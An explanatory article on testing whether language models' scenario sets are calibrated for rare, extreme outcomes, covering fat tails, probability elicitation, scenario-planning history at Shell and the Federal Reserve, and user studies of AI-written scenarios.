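# Are language models' scenarios calibrated for rare and extreme outcomes, and how can this be tested?

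## What would it mean for a set of scenarios to be calibrated?

A scenario is a description of one way the future could go, specific enough that someone could later say whether it happened. Governments, companies and armies write scenarios, usually several at once, to prepare for futures they cannot predict. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too. When a user asks what could happen next, a model produces a scenario set, which is several scenarios offered together as the alternatives worth considering. If the user wants numbers, the model also gives each scenario a probability, called its weight.

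Much of the value of a set of scenarios comes from the unlikely ones, since few planners need help imagining a year much like the last. Deaths from epidemics and wars come largely from a few huge cases, so a set can look sensible for years while omitting or badly underweighting the outcome that causes most of the harm. Forecasters call such an outcome a tail event, meaning one that is far from typical and has a low probability, here usually under 5%.

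Suppose someone asks a model how many people will die in the worst new epidemic of the next ten years, and the model answers with five ranges and a weight for each. The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Deaths | Weight | Chance of passing the bottom of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 55% | – |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 25% | 45% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 12% | 20% |
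| 1 to 10 million | 6% | 8% |
| Over 10 million | 2% | 2% |

The right-hand column comes from adding the weights from the bottom up: 2%, then 2 + 6 = 8%, then 8 + 12 = 20%, then 20 + 25 = 45%. Each figure is an exceedance probability, the chance that a quantity ends above a given threshold. These are more useful than the weights for studying extremes, because redrawing the ranges changes the weights but not the chance of passing 10 million deaths.

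### Coverage and calibration

A set has coverage if one of its scenarios describes the outcome that occurs, whatever weight that scenario carried. The invented set is certain to pass this test because its five ranges include every possible number of deaths. It does so partly through an open-ended last range, which puts 11 million deaths in the same scenario as 2 billion. Any set can reach full coverage by adding "something else happens", but that scenario doesn't help anyone decide what to prepare for. Coverage is a harder test when the scenarios are specific stories. For example, a set with a severe influenza season, a contained regional outbreak and a new coronavirus lacks coverage if a fungus causes the decade's deadliest outbreak.

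Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events given 2%, about 2% should happen. (Statisticians also use "coverage" for the share of outcomes that land inside a forecast interval, which is closer to calibration than to coverage as defined here.)

A set can have either property without the other. If each of the five ranges has a weight of 20%, coverage is still perfect, but the set implies that an epidemic kills over 10 million people in one decade out of five. If such epidemics occur in only one decade out of fifty, the 20% weight is ten times too high.

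The reverse case is a set that omits the last row and keeps the other weights, which then sum to 98%. If those weights were right before, the listed scenarios will still occur at their stated rates over many such questions. But the set has no scenario for what happens in the worst 2% of decades. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls probability outside the listed states "unexpressed mass", and a careful forecaster would at least report it. Rescaling the four remaining weights to sum to 100% would be careless, because it lowers the probability of the worst epidemic from 2% to zero while changing the other weights too little for any practical test to detect. The 55% becomes 56.1%, for example, and the 6% becomes 6.1%.

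In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish outputs that miss part of the range of valid answers from confidence that does not match correctness, though they call both "miscalibration". Separate terms are more useful for scenarios because we fix poor coverage by adding scenarios and poor calibration by changing the probabilities assigned to them.

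The strictest definition of calibration in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) requires that whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, outcomes follow that distribution. Weaker definitions check only averages over all forecasts, so a forecaster who is too high half the time and too low the other half can pass because the errors cancel. Allen and colleagues also show that the standard definitions do not in general guarantee good calibration in the tail. They split the tail into two parts, how often the quantity passes a high threshold and how far beyond it the quantity then goes. In the invented set, the chance that deaths pass 1 million is 8%, and if they do, the chance that they also pass 10 million is 2/8, or one in four. A model could estimate the first chance correctly and still be badly wrong about the second.

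### What one outcome can show

Suppose the decade ends and its worst new epidemic has killed 20 million people. The 2% could still have been correct, because an event with a 2% probability happens one time in fifty.

The outcome is still some evidence. If the model gave the epidemic a 2% chance and a rival gave it 10%, the epidemic was five times as probable under the rival's forecast, and an observer should shift some trust towards the rival. But it is far more likely that no such epidemic comes. In that case the two models gave 98% and 90% to what happened, a ratio of only 1.09, so the observer learns almost nothing from ten years of waiting. A single outcome can refute only a weight of zero or very close to it. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) makes the same point about theories, arguing that one extreme event can falsify a theory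 but one successful prediction cannot validate it.

Pooling questions makes calibration easier to test, but it takes many of them. Suppose a model gives a 2% probability to each of fifty unrelated events. On average, one should happen, but even if the probabilities are correct, there is a 36% chance that none does (0.98^50). If the true probability of each event is 4%, the chance that none happens is still 13%. Seeing none of the fifty events therefore cannot distinguish a well-calibrated model from one whose probabilities are off by a factor of two, whatever scoring formula is used.

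Instead of waiting for outcomes, we can compare a weight with a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. The cases chosen as comparable are the reference class, and the base rate depends heavily on that choice. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, uses a list of 72 historical epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people. One of them, the Black Death, killed about 138 million, which gives a base rate of 1 in 72, or 1.4%. Among the 55 epidemics that killed more than 10,000 people, the rate is 1.8%. Corral also warns that medieval epidemics spread differently from modern ones and met weaker countermeasures. Starting the count in 1485 for that reason, and ending it in 2000, excludes the Black Death and gives a rate of 0 in 50, which does not prove that the risk is zero. All three figures are rates per epidemic,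 but the invented question asks about the worst epidemic in a decade, so even a rate from the right reference class would need converting before it could be compared with the model's 2%.

### Fat tails

How much a misjudged 2% matters depends on how quickly extreme values become improbable. In a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes adult heights fairly well, this happens very quickly. The chance of a value more than 3 standard deviations above the average is about 0.1%. The chance of a value more than 6 standard deviations above it is about one in a billion, which is more than a million times smaller.

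A fat-tailed quantity behaves differently. For large values x, its exceedance probability follows a power law:

P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−a)

The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a fatter tail. Doubling x multiplies the probability by 2^(−a), so with a = 2 each doubling cuts the probability to a quarter. With a = 0.5, even a tenfold increase in x leaves about a third of the probability.

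Any two exceedance probabilities imply an exponent for the stretch between them. When the thresholds are a factor of ten apart, the formula is short:

a = log10 [ P(X > x) / P(X > 10x) ]

In the invented set, the chance of exceedance falls from 45% at 10,000 deaths to 20% at 100,000, which gives an exponent of log10(2.25), or about 0.35. The next two falls, to 8% and then to 2%, give exponents of about 0.40 and 0.60. The tail is therefore very fat throughout and thins somewhat towards the end. If the exponent had stayed at 0.40 for the last step, the last weight would have been 3.2% instead of 2%. The exponent can also be used to question the open-ended last row. If it stayed at 0.60, the chance of passing 100 million deaths would be 0.5%, and a user could ask the model whether that figure is reasonable.

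When a is small, averages are uninformative. The average of a quantity like deaths equals the area under its exceedance curve, and under a power law each tenfold stretch of that curve adds 10^(1−a) times as much area as the stretch before. With a = 2, each stretch adds a tenth as much as the previous one, so the total converges quickly. With a = 1 every stretch adds the same amount, and below 1 each adds more than the last, so in both cases the average is infinite. Real epidemics cannot kill more people than exist, which makes the true average finite, but its value depends almost entirely on the most extreme cases.

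If each range in the invented set, for example, is represented by a round figure (1,000, 30,000, 300,000, 3 million and 30 million deaths), the weighted average is about 820,000 deaths, and the 2% scenario accounts for 73% of it. The label "over 10 million" fits 100 million as well as it fits 30 million, and using the higher figure raises the average to 2.2 million. Yet the most likely outcome, at 55%, is fewer than 10,000 deaths. A forecaster who must give one number can give the typical case, which ignores the catastrophe, or the average, which depends on a guess about the death toll in the last row.

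The historical data that Corral used, from Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), show the same gap, with an average of 4.9 million deaths and a median of 76,000. Cirillo and Taleb estimate an exponent of about 0.62. Corral disputes that the record can establish a power law, because the fitted exponent keeps rising with the threshold, from 0.34 above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and past 1 at the top. A log-normal curve, which has a long tail but a finite average, fits equally well. Since the exponents rise in the historical data too, the rising exponents in the invented set are not by themselves a sign of a mistake.

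Collecting more data is a poor remedy. Taleb and colleagues cite a calculation showing that a power law with an exponent of about 1.13 needs roughly 10^14 observations before its sample average is as reliable as the average of 30 draws from a normal distribution. They accept that exceedance probabilities can be forecast even where averages cannot. But they argue that these probabilities are close to useless for managing risk, since a small error in the probability of an extreme becomes a large error in the expected loss. In the invented set, for example, moving one percentage point from the last row to the first lowers the average by more than a third. This sensitivity is a good reason not to set a budget from a weighted scenario set alone, and to care whether a weight of 2% should have been 1%.

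### Three ways to get a weight from a language model

Researchers can obtain the weights a model gives to scenarios in several ways, and the method affects the result. The simplest is to ask the model to state a probability. Researchers can also ask the same question many times, each time in a new conversation, and count the share of answers in which a scenario appears. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the developer gives access to these probabilities, researchers can read off the probability of the words of an answer, for example the letter that stands for "over 10 million" in a multiple-choice question.

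For a one-word answer at default settings, the share of samples containing a word estimates the word's token probability, so researchers count samples when a company hides the token probabilities. Longer answers are harder to measure because the same idea can be worded in many ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single idea. A pandemic with 20 million deaths can be described in thousands of ways, so the probability of any one phrase is a poor guide to the probability of the event until researchers group the phrases by meaning.

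Stated probabilities differ from both for a deeper reason, which *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that imitates written text will produce "heads" as often as people write it, which need not be 70% of the time. A model trained to give the best answer should predict heads every time, because that maximizes its chance of being right. Only a model asked for the probability itself should answer "70%". Similarly, a model that predicts "under 10,000 deaths" from an epidemic in 200 runs out of 200 may be giving its best guess each time, so the absence of catastrophes would not show that it assigns them zero probability.

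In experiments, language models told to choose between options with set probabilities almost always pick the likeliest one. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to pick between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It picked the likelier option in all 200 calls, yet described the 70/30 split correctly when asked for the distribution. With five options at 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%, it chose the 40% option every time. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found much the same result in three newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model made 960 decisions between two options with unequal probabilities, some as low as 1 in 100. Following those probabilities would have produced the less likely option about 166 times, but Haiku and Gemini never chose it and Luna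 chose it 6 times. When given a random-number tool, each model chose it between 168 and 179 times.

Token probabilities can also overstate a rare outcome. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, and it put 67.8% of its probability on the word "Heads". In all three experiments the researchers supplied the correct probabilities, so the results concern whether a model can act on a number it has been given, not whether it can come up with a good number for an epidemic.

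None of this makes the stated probability trustworthy by default. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that token probabilities tend to be better than stated confidence at distinguishing a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which stated probabilities were better calibrated. These findings are compatible, since a measure can rank answers well even if its values are too high or too low. For scenario weights, the values themselves matter, which favours asking the model to state its probabilities.

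*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the best evidence for asking models for their probabilities. Smolin and Wilder gave a range of models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted most of the answers, and stated probabilities measured it relatively well. But consistent answers can still be inaccurate, and the study did not single out events as rare as 2%. Rounding could be a particular problem for such events. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that models' stated confidence in their answers fell mostly between 80 and 100% and mostly on multiples of five. A model that used only multiples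 of five would have to give the worst epidemic in the invented set a probability of either 0% or 5%.

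## How do planners build scenarios, and when do they attach probabilities?

Scenario planning grew out of American military research after the Second World War. Nuclear strategists had no past cases to learn from, so Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation (a research institute founded by the US Air Force), wrote imagined histories instead. Companies later adopted the method and made it more systematic. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes the best-known version, in which planners pick two uncertainties and build four futures from them.

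### A standard exercise

Suppose a health ministry wants to prepare for the worst new epidemic of the next ten years. Its planners first define the question and the decision that depends on it, such as how much vaccine-making capacity to pay for. They then list the factors that could change the outcome, called driving forces. These include how a pathogen spreads, how fast laboratories can produce a vaccine, how much people travel, and whether governments share data. The planners choose the two that matter most and are hardest to predict, which might be whether people infect others before they feel ill and whether a vaccine takes months or years.

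Planners take each driver at its two extremes, which gives four combinations. In the mildest, only people with symptoms spread the disease and a vaccine arrives within months, while in the worst, people spread it unknowingly and the vaccine takes years. The planners write a narrative for each combination, often by "backcasting", which means assuming that future has arrived and working out what led to it. Finally, they choose signposts, which are early signs that events are moving towards one of the four. For example, a cluster of patients who never met anyone visibly ill would be a signpost that people are spreading the disease unknowingly.

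Planners judge scenarios by several criteria, which *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects from the literature. Each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should challenge the organization's expectations. The scenarios should also differ in structure rather than vary a single base case. None of these criteria concerns a scenario's probability, and a set that meets them all can still have poor coverage. If the ministry listed ten driving forces with two values each, the four narratives would describe only four of the 1,024 combinations. A force that everyone regards as settled never becomes one of the two drivers, so if it changes, all four narratives may be wrong.

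### Shell and the 1973 oil embargo

Scenario planning gained much of its fame from its use at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Wack (1985) described that work in *Scenarios*, after retiring as head of the division that wrote Shell's scenarios.

Shell's scenario work began in 1970, when its French company built a two-by-two from the availability of natural gas and whether France would liberalize its oil market. Wack concluded that combining such obvious uncertainties "did not help much" with decisions. Shell's next set, in 1971, had a surprise-free scenario, one in which the oil-producing governments tripled their tax take, one with half the economic growth, and one in which coal and nuclear power gained at oil's expense. Top managers could not see what action to take in response to any of these scenarios.

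The planners then studied the oil producers one at a time. If Saudi Arabia pumped as much as the oil companies assumed, it would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had a reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would begin to shrink after about five years, which gave it a reason to prefer higher prices to higher output. No exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the money. The planners came to see a disruption of supply as a "predetermined element", Wack's term for a consequence that past events have made almost certain.

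In September 1972 Shell's planners presented six scenarios in two families. Family A had a supply disruption in 1975, when the price agreement between producers and oil companies was due for renegotiation, and its three scenarios differed in how the world responded. Family B assumed there would be enough oil, and the planners wrote it mainly to show managers how much would have to go right. One of its scenarios required three "miracles": large discoveries in every oil province at once, producers happy to drain their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war, accident or peak in demand that called for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one province at 30%, but thought the chance of finding them in all provinces was very small. If there were only three provinces and the discoveries were independent, the chance would be 0.3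 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Shell's planners did not assign probabilities to their scenarios, but they did judge how likely they were. Wack calls family A "the most likely outcome", and the argument against the three miracles is that they were improbable. In the 1973 set, the planners dropped family B and treated the disruption as certain, with only its date and size uncertain. They kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years later, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

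Shell's 1972 scenarios described a supply disruption but placed it about two years later than the embargo, which came in October 1973. Whether they covered the embargo therefore depends on how strictly one reads them. Their calibration can't be checked because they had no probabilities attached. They also had less effect on Shell than is often claimed. By Wack's own account, no more than a third of its critical decision centres were really acting on them.

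Historians have reasons to be wary of the story. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a study based on the scenario archives in Oxford, describes a "mythologization" of the scenarios in the management literature, and argues that a corporate history by economic historians on Shell's payroll helped make the scenarios a global brand. It also dates the set known as "the Rapids" to 1972, whereas Wack dates it to 1973. A warning in 1972 would have given the company at least ten months to prepare, while one in 1973 might have given it very few. Even if every detail is right, people remember this exercise because its main scenario came true. To know how often scenario sets include what happens, we would also need to examine the forgotten sets.

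### Plausible or probable?

Many planners refuse on principle to attach probabilities to scenarios. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues set out the view of the Oxford school of scenario planning, which holds that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable" because planners work under deep uncertainty, where nobody can judge what is probable. The scenarios are meant to challenge an organization's "ghost scenario", the unspoken picture of the future on which it has already based its strategy. Unum, a British insurer that sells employee benefits, picked out two assumptions in its ghost scenario, about how AI would affect the demand for workers and how far the government would intervene in the labour market. It then developed three alternative scenarios, using a language model to draft the narratives.

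Attaching a probability to a scenario could defeat that purpose, because a manager who hears that an alternative has a 5% chance has an excuse to go back to the ghost scenario and stop thinking. Wack writes that Shell turned to scenarios because it had come to see forecasts as "a dangerous substitute for real thinking" in uncertain times. Some central banks have reached a similar position. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2025 the Bank of Canada replaced its usual forecast with two scenarios and gave no relative probabilities, because it judged that uncertainty about US trade policy would make any central forecast spuriously precise.

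Critics reply that decision-makers need to know which future is more likely. Scoblic and Tetlock discuss a RAND report with four scenarios for China in 2050, labelled triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. A government can't prepare fully for all four, and it implicitly weights them when it divides its budget among them. Adrian and colleagues observe that policymakers who see an adverse scenario naturally ask whether it warrants a response, and that private forecasting firms often attach weights because their clients want them.

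If scenarios come without probabilities, readers have to supply their own, and how convincing a story sounds is a poor guide to how likely it is. Scoblic and Tetlock warn that people might think a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is about 33%.

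Planners need some sense of likelihood to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include, so the claim that nobody can judge probabilities under deep uncertainty seems too strong. False precision is a stronger objection to attaching probabilities, especially in the tail, where there may be no evidence to separate 1% from 3%. But scenarios without probabilities can only be tested for coverage, so testing whether a language model's scenarios are calibrated requires asking for them.

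### Does working through scenarios improve judgement?

For a book published in 2005, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-wrote *A Better Crystal Ball*, had political experts work through scenarios for how events in a region might turn out and give probabilities. According to a summary by Econlib (2006), the exercise made them less accurate because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Tetlock calls experts who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions "foxes", and those who explain events through one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes forecast better in most of his research, but this exercise hurt the accuracy of foxes who specialized in the topic the most. Hedgehogs fared better because they dogmatically dismissed the odd possibilities.

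The finding about events that did not happen needs careful interpretation. Most unlikely events don't happen, so an exercise that raises their probabilities will usually look harmful over a small number of questions, even if the original probabilities were too low. The investment site CXO Advisory notes in its summary of the book that the experts' probabilities for competing alternatives could add up to more than 100%. This is better evidence of a mistake, because such probabilities are wrong whatever happens. A likely explanation is that imagining a path to an outcome makes it seem more probable, while nothing prompts the expert to lower the probabilities of the other outcomes by the same total.

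A later experiment found that scenario training made forecasts more accurate, though probability training helped more. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned participants in a tournament run for US intelligence to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes, and the probability course covered base rates and averaging several estimates. Among people who worked alone, the average Brier score (from 0 to 2, where lower is better) for forecasts made in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In a question's last week, however, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than teams with none, at 0.24 against 0.22.

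These results need not conflict with Tetlock's. The scenario course encouraged people to think of more futures, but it also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. It may have helped by teaching people to avoid these mistakes, which Tetlock had found. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about ten-year scenarios.

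Planners hope that scenarios will counter tunnel vision and anchoring (staying too close to a first idea), but Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed. Scoblic and Tetlock report that forecasters point to a lack of consistent evidence for the supposed benefits of scenario planning. Company case studies seldom test whether scenarios were accurate. Ramirez and colleagues, for example, estimate that AI tools cut the time needed to produce narratives and videos by 40% at Unum and 50% at the Finnish food company Fazer, and they describe lively discussions among managers, but they do not compare either company's scenarios with later events. Because the accuracy of human planners' scenarios is largely unknown, matching them would not show that a language model's scenarios are accurate.

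### Building weights from smaller questions

Planners who want probabilities often start by assigning them to individual events rather than whole scenarios. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed one such method, cross-impact analysis, in 1966. Experts list the events that matter, give each a probability, and then estimate how much each event, if it occurred, would change the probability of the others.

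Suppose a failed harvest has a 10% chance and export bans on grain have a 20% chance. If the two were independent, both would happen 2% of the time. But if experts think a failed harvest would raise the chance of export bans to 60%, the probability of both is 10% × 60% = 6%. For a longer list of events, a computer simulates them one at a time in random order. It randomly determines whether each event happens, based on its current probability, and then adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events. After thousands of runs, the share that end in a particular combination is that scenario's estimated probability.

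The method suits disasters in which several things fail at once, which planners easily underweight if they treat each failure as separate. It also requires a lot of guesswork. Ten events require 90 estimates of how one affects another, and these still leave out effects that arise only when three events occur together.

Scoblic and Tetlock propose forecasting the signposts of a distant scenario instead of giving the scenario itself a probability. For a scenario in which China is triumphant in 2050, they suggested asking in 2020 whether China would control Itu Aba, an island then held by Taiwan, by the end of that year, and whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Each question must pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. If the forecasts for a cluster of these questions all move in the same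 direction, the scenario has become more credible.

Clusters of short-range questions make scenarios partly testable, because forecasts on those questions can be scored within months or a few years. Scoblic and Tetlock say that for events three to five years ahead, even the best forecasters' predictions become hard to tell apart from random guessing. But they give no rule for turning the answers in a cluster into a weight for the scenario.

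Conditional trees provide one. A forecaster gives the probability of an early indicator C, and then the probability of the distant outcome U both if C happens and if it does not. The overall probability follows:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

In the invented epidemic example, a new epidemic that kills over 10 million people had a 2% chance. One possible indicator is the discovery, within three years, of a new virus that spreads easily between people, with an assumed chance of 10%. If the forecaster would put the large epidemic at 11% after such a discovery and at 1% without it, the total is 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. Learning whether the discovery happened would move the forecast up 9 points with a probability of 10% and down 1 point with a probability of 90%, an average change of 1.8 points. An indicator that would raise the forecast to 50%, but has only one chance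 in a thousand of happening, would move it by about 0.1 points on average, so it is much less useful to watch for, even though it sounds more alarming.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried the method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters, people who have been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, and turned indicators from the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave the probabilities. The interview-based questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions with the same time limit on two forecasting websites, measured by how much the forecasters expected the answers to change their minds.

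Eight people is a very small sample, and "informative" means informative according to the forecasters themselves. In 2030, researchers can check the forecasters' probabilities for the indicators and whether they change their minds as much as they expected. The weight of the extreme scenario depends on the conditional probabilities of extinction, which will remain untested.

### Fitting scenarios to a distribution

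Central banks face the problem from the other side, since they often have a full probability distribution and a set of scenarios but no link between them. Staff at the US Federal Reserve Board brief its policymakers with a document called the Tealbook. In December 2018 its chapter on risk contained two tools. One was a set of alternative scenarios, such as a recession that starts in the financial system, each with a story and a path for the economy but no probability. The other was a predictive distribution, which gave probabilities for different rates of growth and no story. Adrian and colleagues point out that a policymaker who wanted the probability of a financial recession could find it in neither. (The New York Fed, one of the system's regional banks, did weight its own scenarios, by judgement.)

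Their solution, the Scenario Synthesis, starts by treating each scenario as a distribution, since a credit crunch could lead to a range of growth rates. It then mixes these distributions:

f(y) = w₀p₀(y) + w₁p₁(y) + … + wₙpₙ(y)

Here y is growth, p₀ is the distribution under the baseline forecast, p₁ to pₙ are the distributions under the scenarios, and the weights w add up to 1. The computer looks for the weights that bring the mixture f as close as possible to a reference distribution p, such as the one in the second tool. It measures closeness by

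M = ∫ f(y)p(y) / [f(y) + p(y)] dy

M can be interpreted as how often someone would wrongly guess whether a growth figure came from the mixture or the reference. A coin flip decides the source, and the guesser, who knows both distributions, chooses each with its probability given the figure. If the distributions are identical, the figure doesn't help the guesser and M is 0.5, its highest possible value. The method also caps each scenario's weight at the baseline's and makes a small adjustment to keep weights away from zero.

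The table shows an invented example with three scenarios: the baseline, a mild recession and a boom. It leaves out the small adjustment. The best weights are 60% for the baseline and 20% for each of the other two.

| Growth next year | Baseline | Mild recession | Boom | Mixture | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| −3% to 0% | 10% | 70% | 0% | 20% | 19% |
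| 0% to 3% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 57% |
| Above 3% | 10% | 0% | 70% | 20% | 19% |

The second row of the mixture, for example, is 0.6 × 10% + 0.2 × 70% = 20%. The reference gives a 5% chance to a slump worse than −3%, but every scenario gives it zero probability, so no choice of weights can give it any. The best available mixture spreads the missing 5% over the other rows in proportion to their reference probabilities. The best weights would have been the same if the reference had been 0, 20, 60 and 20%. A reader who saw only the weights therefore couldn't tell whether the reference gave such a slump a 5% chance or none.

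The measure of fit, M, is 0.487 in this example, just 0.013 below its maximum, so it barely reflects the mismatch. A mixture that missed a 2% tail but was otherwise perfect would fall only 0.005 short of the maximum, less than the 0.008 shortfall in a 2018 case where Adrian and colleagues call the fit excellent. They also say that where the two distributions differ is more informative than the size of the gap. Checking where they differ is essential for tail events, and the simplest precaution is to compare the chances of exceeding extreme thresholds directly.

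Adding a financial crisis scenario solves the problem in the example. Suppose a crisis would bring growth below −3% half the time and between −3% and 0% the other half. The mixture can then match the reference exactly, with 60% on the baseline, about 11% on the mild recession, 19% on the boom and 10% on the crisis. The crisis gets twice the slump's 5% probability because only half of the crises in the example lead to a slump.

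The Federal Reserve's own scenarios failed in this way just before the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2007, the month economists later identified as the start of the recession, Board staff presented seven scenarios for the US economy. The most severe, a credit crunch, had growth of −0.4% in 2008, against 1.3% in the baseline. Adrian and colleagues compared the scenarios with the New York Fed's distribution from the same month, which by their conversion gave a 25% chance of negative growth. Even with the best weights, the scenarios put too little probability on bad outcomes, and M reached only 0.43. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), an earlier paper by the same economists, likewise found that the scenarios put no probability on low growth rates that were a real possibility under the reference distribution.

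Board staff had seen the danger and replaced an earlier, milder scenario about the fallout from a housing slump with the credit crunch scenario. But they built all seven scenarios with one economic model that had no mechanism for bank runs or fire sales, so the model could hardly produce a realistic crash.

The paper discusses two remedies for scenarios that miss part of the distribution. Planners can write new scenarios for that part, or they can add a "backstop", a deliberately wide distribution with no story attached. The backstop improves the fit but helps planners as little as "something else happens" does in a list of scenarios.

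Adrian and colleagues say that even when the fit is good, the weights can be read as probabilities only if the scenarios and the reference come from the same model and the scenarios cover every possibility without overlap. In the 2007 case, the credit crunch, the baseline and two optimistic scenarios each received 23.8%. The tie suggests that this number came from the rule that no scenario can get more weight than the baseline.

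The weights also depend on the reference distribution, especially for rare scenarios. The financial recession scenario in the December 2018 Tealbook gets a weight of 6.9% with the New York Fed's distribution as the reference, but 0.3% with the Board's own distribution for the same month. The two distributions looked broadly alike in the middle and differed mainly in their tails, so whoever supplies the reference in effect decides how likely the extreme outcome is.

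## What do language models write when asked for scenarios, and does it include the tail?

Planners began to experiment with ChatGPT within months of its release in November 2022. Spaniol and Rowland (2023), in *AI‐assisted scenario generation for strategic planning*, observed that it could write scenarios on seemingly any topic at essentially no cost. They judged the results useful as base material for human planners, who still had to work to get good answers from it. They were reflecting on practice rather than running an experiment, and ChatGPT has improved a great deal since.

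By mid-2025, foresight experts commonly used AI to develop scenarios. In an OECD and World Economic Forum survey of 167 such experts in 55 countries, 63% reported doing so, according to UNSW Business School's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*. Widespread use is little evidence of the scenarios' quality. Studies that showed AI-generated scenarios to readers have mostly measured whether they found them useful or believable.

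### What the user studies measured

The Time Machine, a tool that its developers described in 2025, uses GPT-4 to turn a hypothesis about the future and up to four large trends into a written scenario. The developers ran six workshops, mostly with people who work in health care, in which 222 participants produced 198 scenarios. After each scenario, participants answered yes or no to whether it started a debate and whether it contributed new ideas. Depending on the workshop, between 47% and 94% said yes to the first question and between 50% and 100% to the second. Neither question measures how likely a scenario is. The developers also left out "black swans" (rare, unpredictable events with severe effects) unless a user typed one into the hypothesis, so the tool's coverage of the tail depends on what its users already have in mind.

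In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) came closer to addressing likelihood. They had GPT-4 write short stories, set in the United States in 2029, about harms that generative AI could cause through the news media. GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if a transparency rule from the EU's AI Act were in force. The researchers discarded the harms that GPT-4 did not depict and showed the remaining 117 pairs of stories to 234 people. Each reader scored a few of them from 1 to 5 on severity, plausibility, the number of people affected and how much the harm fell on vulnerable groups. The original stories averaged 3.94 for plausibility and 3.66 for severity. Under the transparency rule, severity fell by an average of 0.38 points and plausibility by only 0.03.

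A plausibility score of 3.94 doesn't measure how probable a story is, since a reader can reasonably think that something may happen but probably won't. No one can compare the stories with events until 2029.

Before their main study, Barnett and colleagues asked GPT-4 for stories on ten broad themes, such as education or well-being, giving it only the theme and running each prompt ten times. They compared the stories with a list of 50 specific harms from earlier research. For well-being, nine of the ten stories concerned mental harm, two mentioned addiction, two mentioned harm to reputation, and none mentioned physical harm, which is arguably the gravest of the four. Trustworthiness was the only theme for which GPT-4 covered every listed harm.

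Ten runs are too few to show that a model never writes about a harm, since one that appears in a quarter of all stories still has a 6% chance of being absent from ten (0.75^10). But even when the researchers named each harm in the prompt, GPT-4 failed to depict 11 of the 50 adequately, including discrimination, which the researchers suspect a content filter blocked. People wrote the list of harms, so the test shows only what GPT-4 left out compared with what people imagined, and both may have left out what will actually happen.

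The company cases that Ramirez and colleagues describe tell us even less about a model's coverage, because people chose the futures. At Fazer, 20 managers spent two days on eight assumptions about the business before anyone used a language model to develop the results, and outside experts then reviewed the descriptions. At Unum, groups of staff worked out the chains of events on paper, and the strategy team gave the model nearly finished scenarios to turn into narratives about 2040. If an important outcome is missing from either company's scenarios, the staff probably left it out, not the model.

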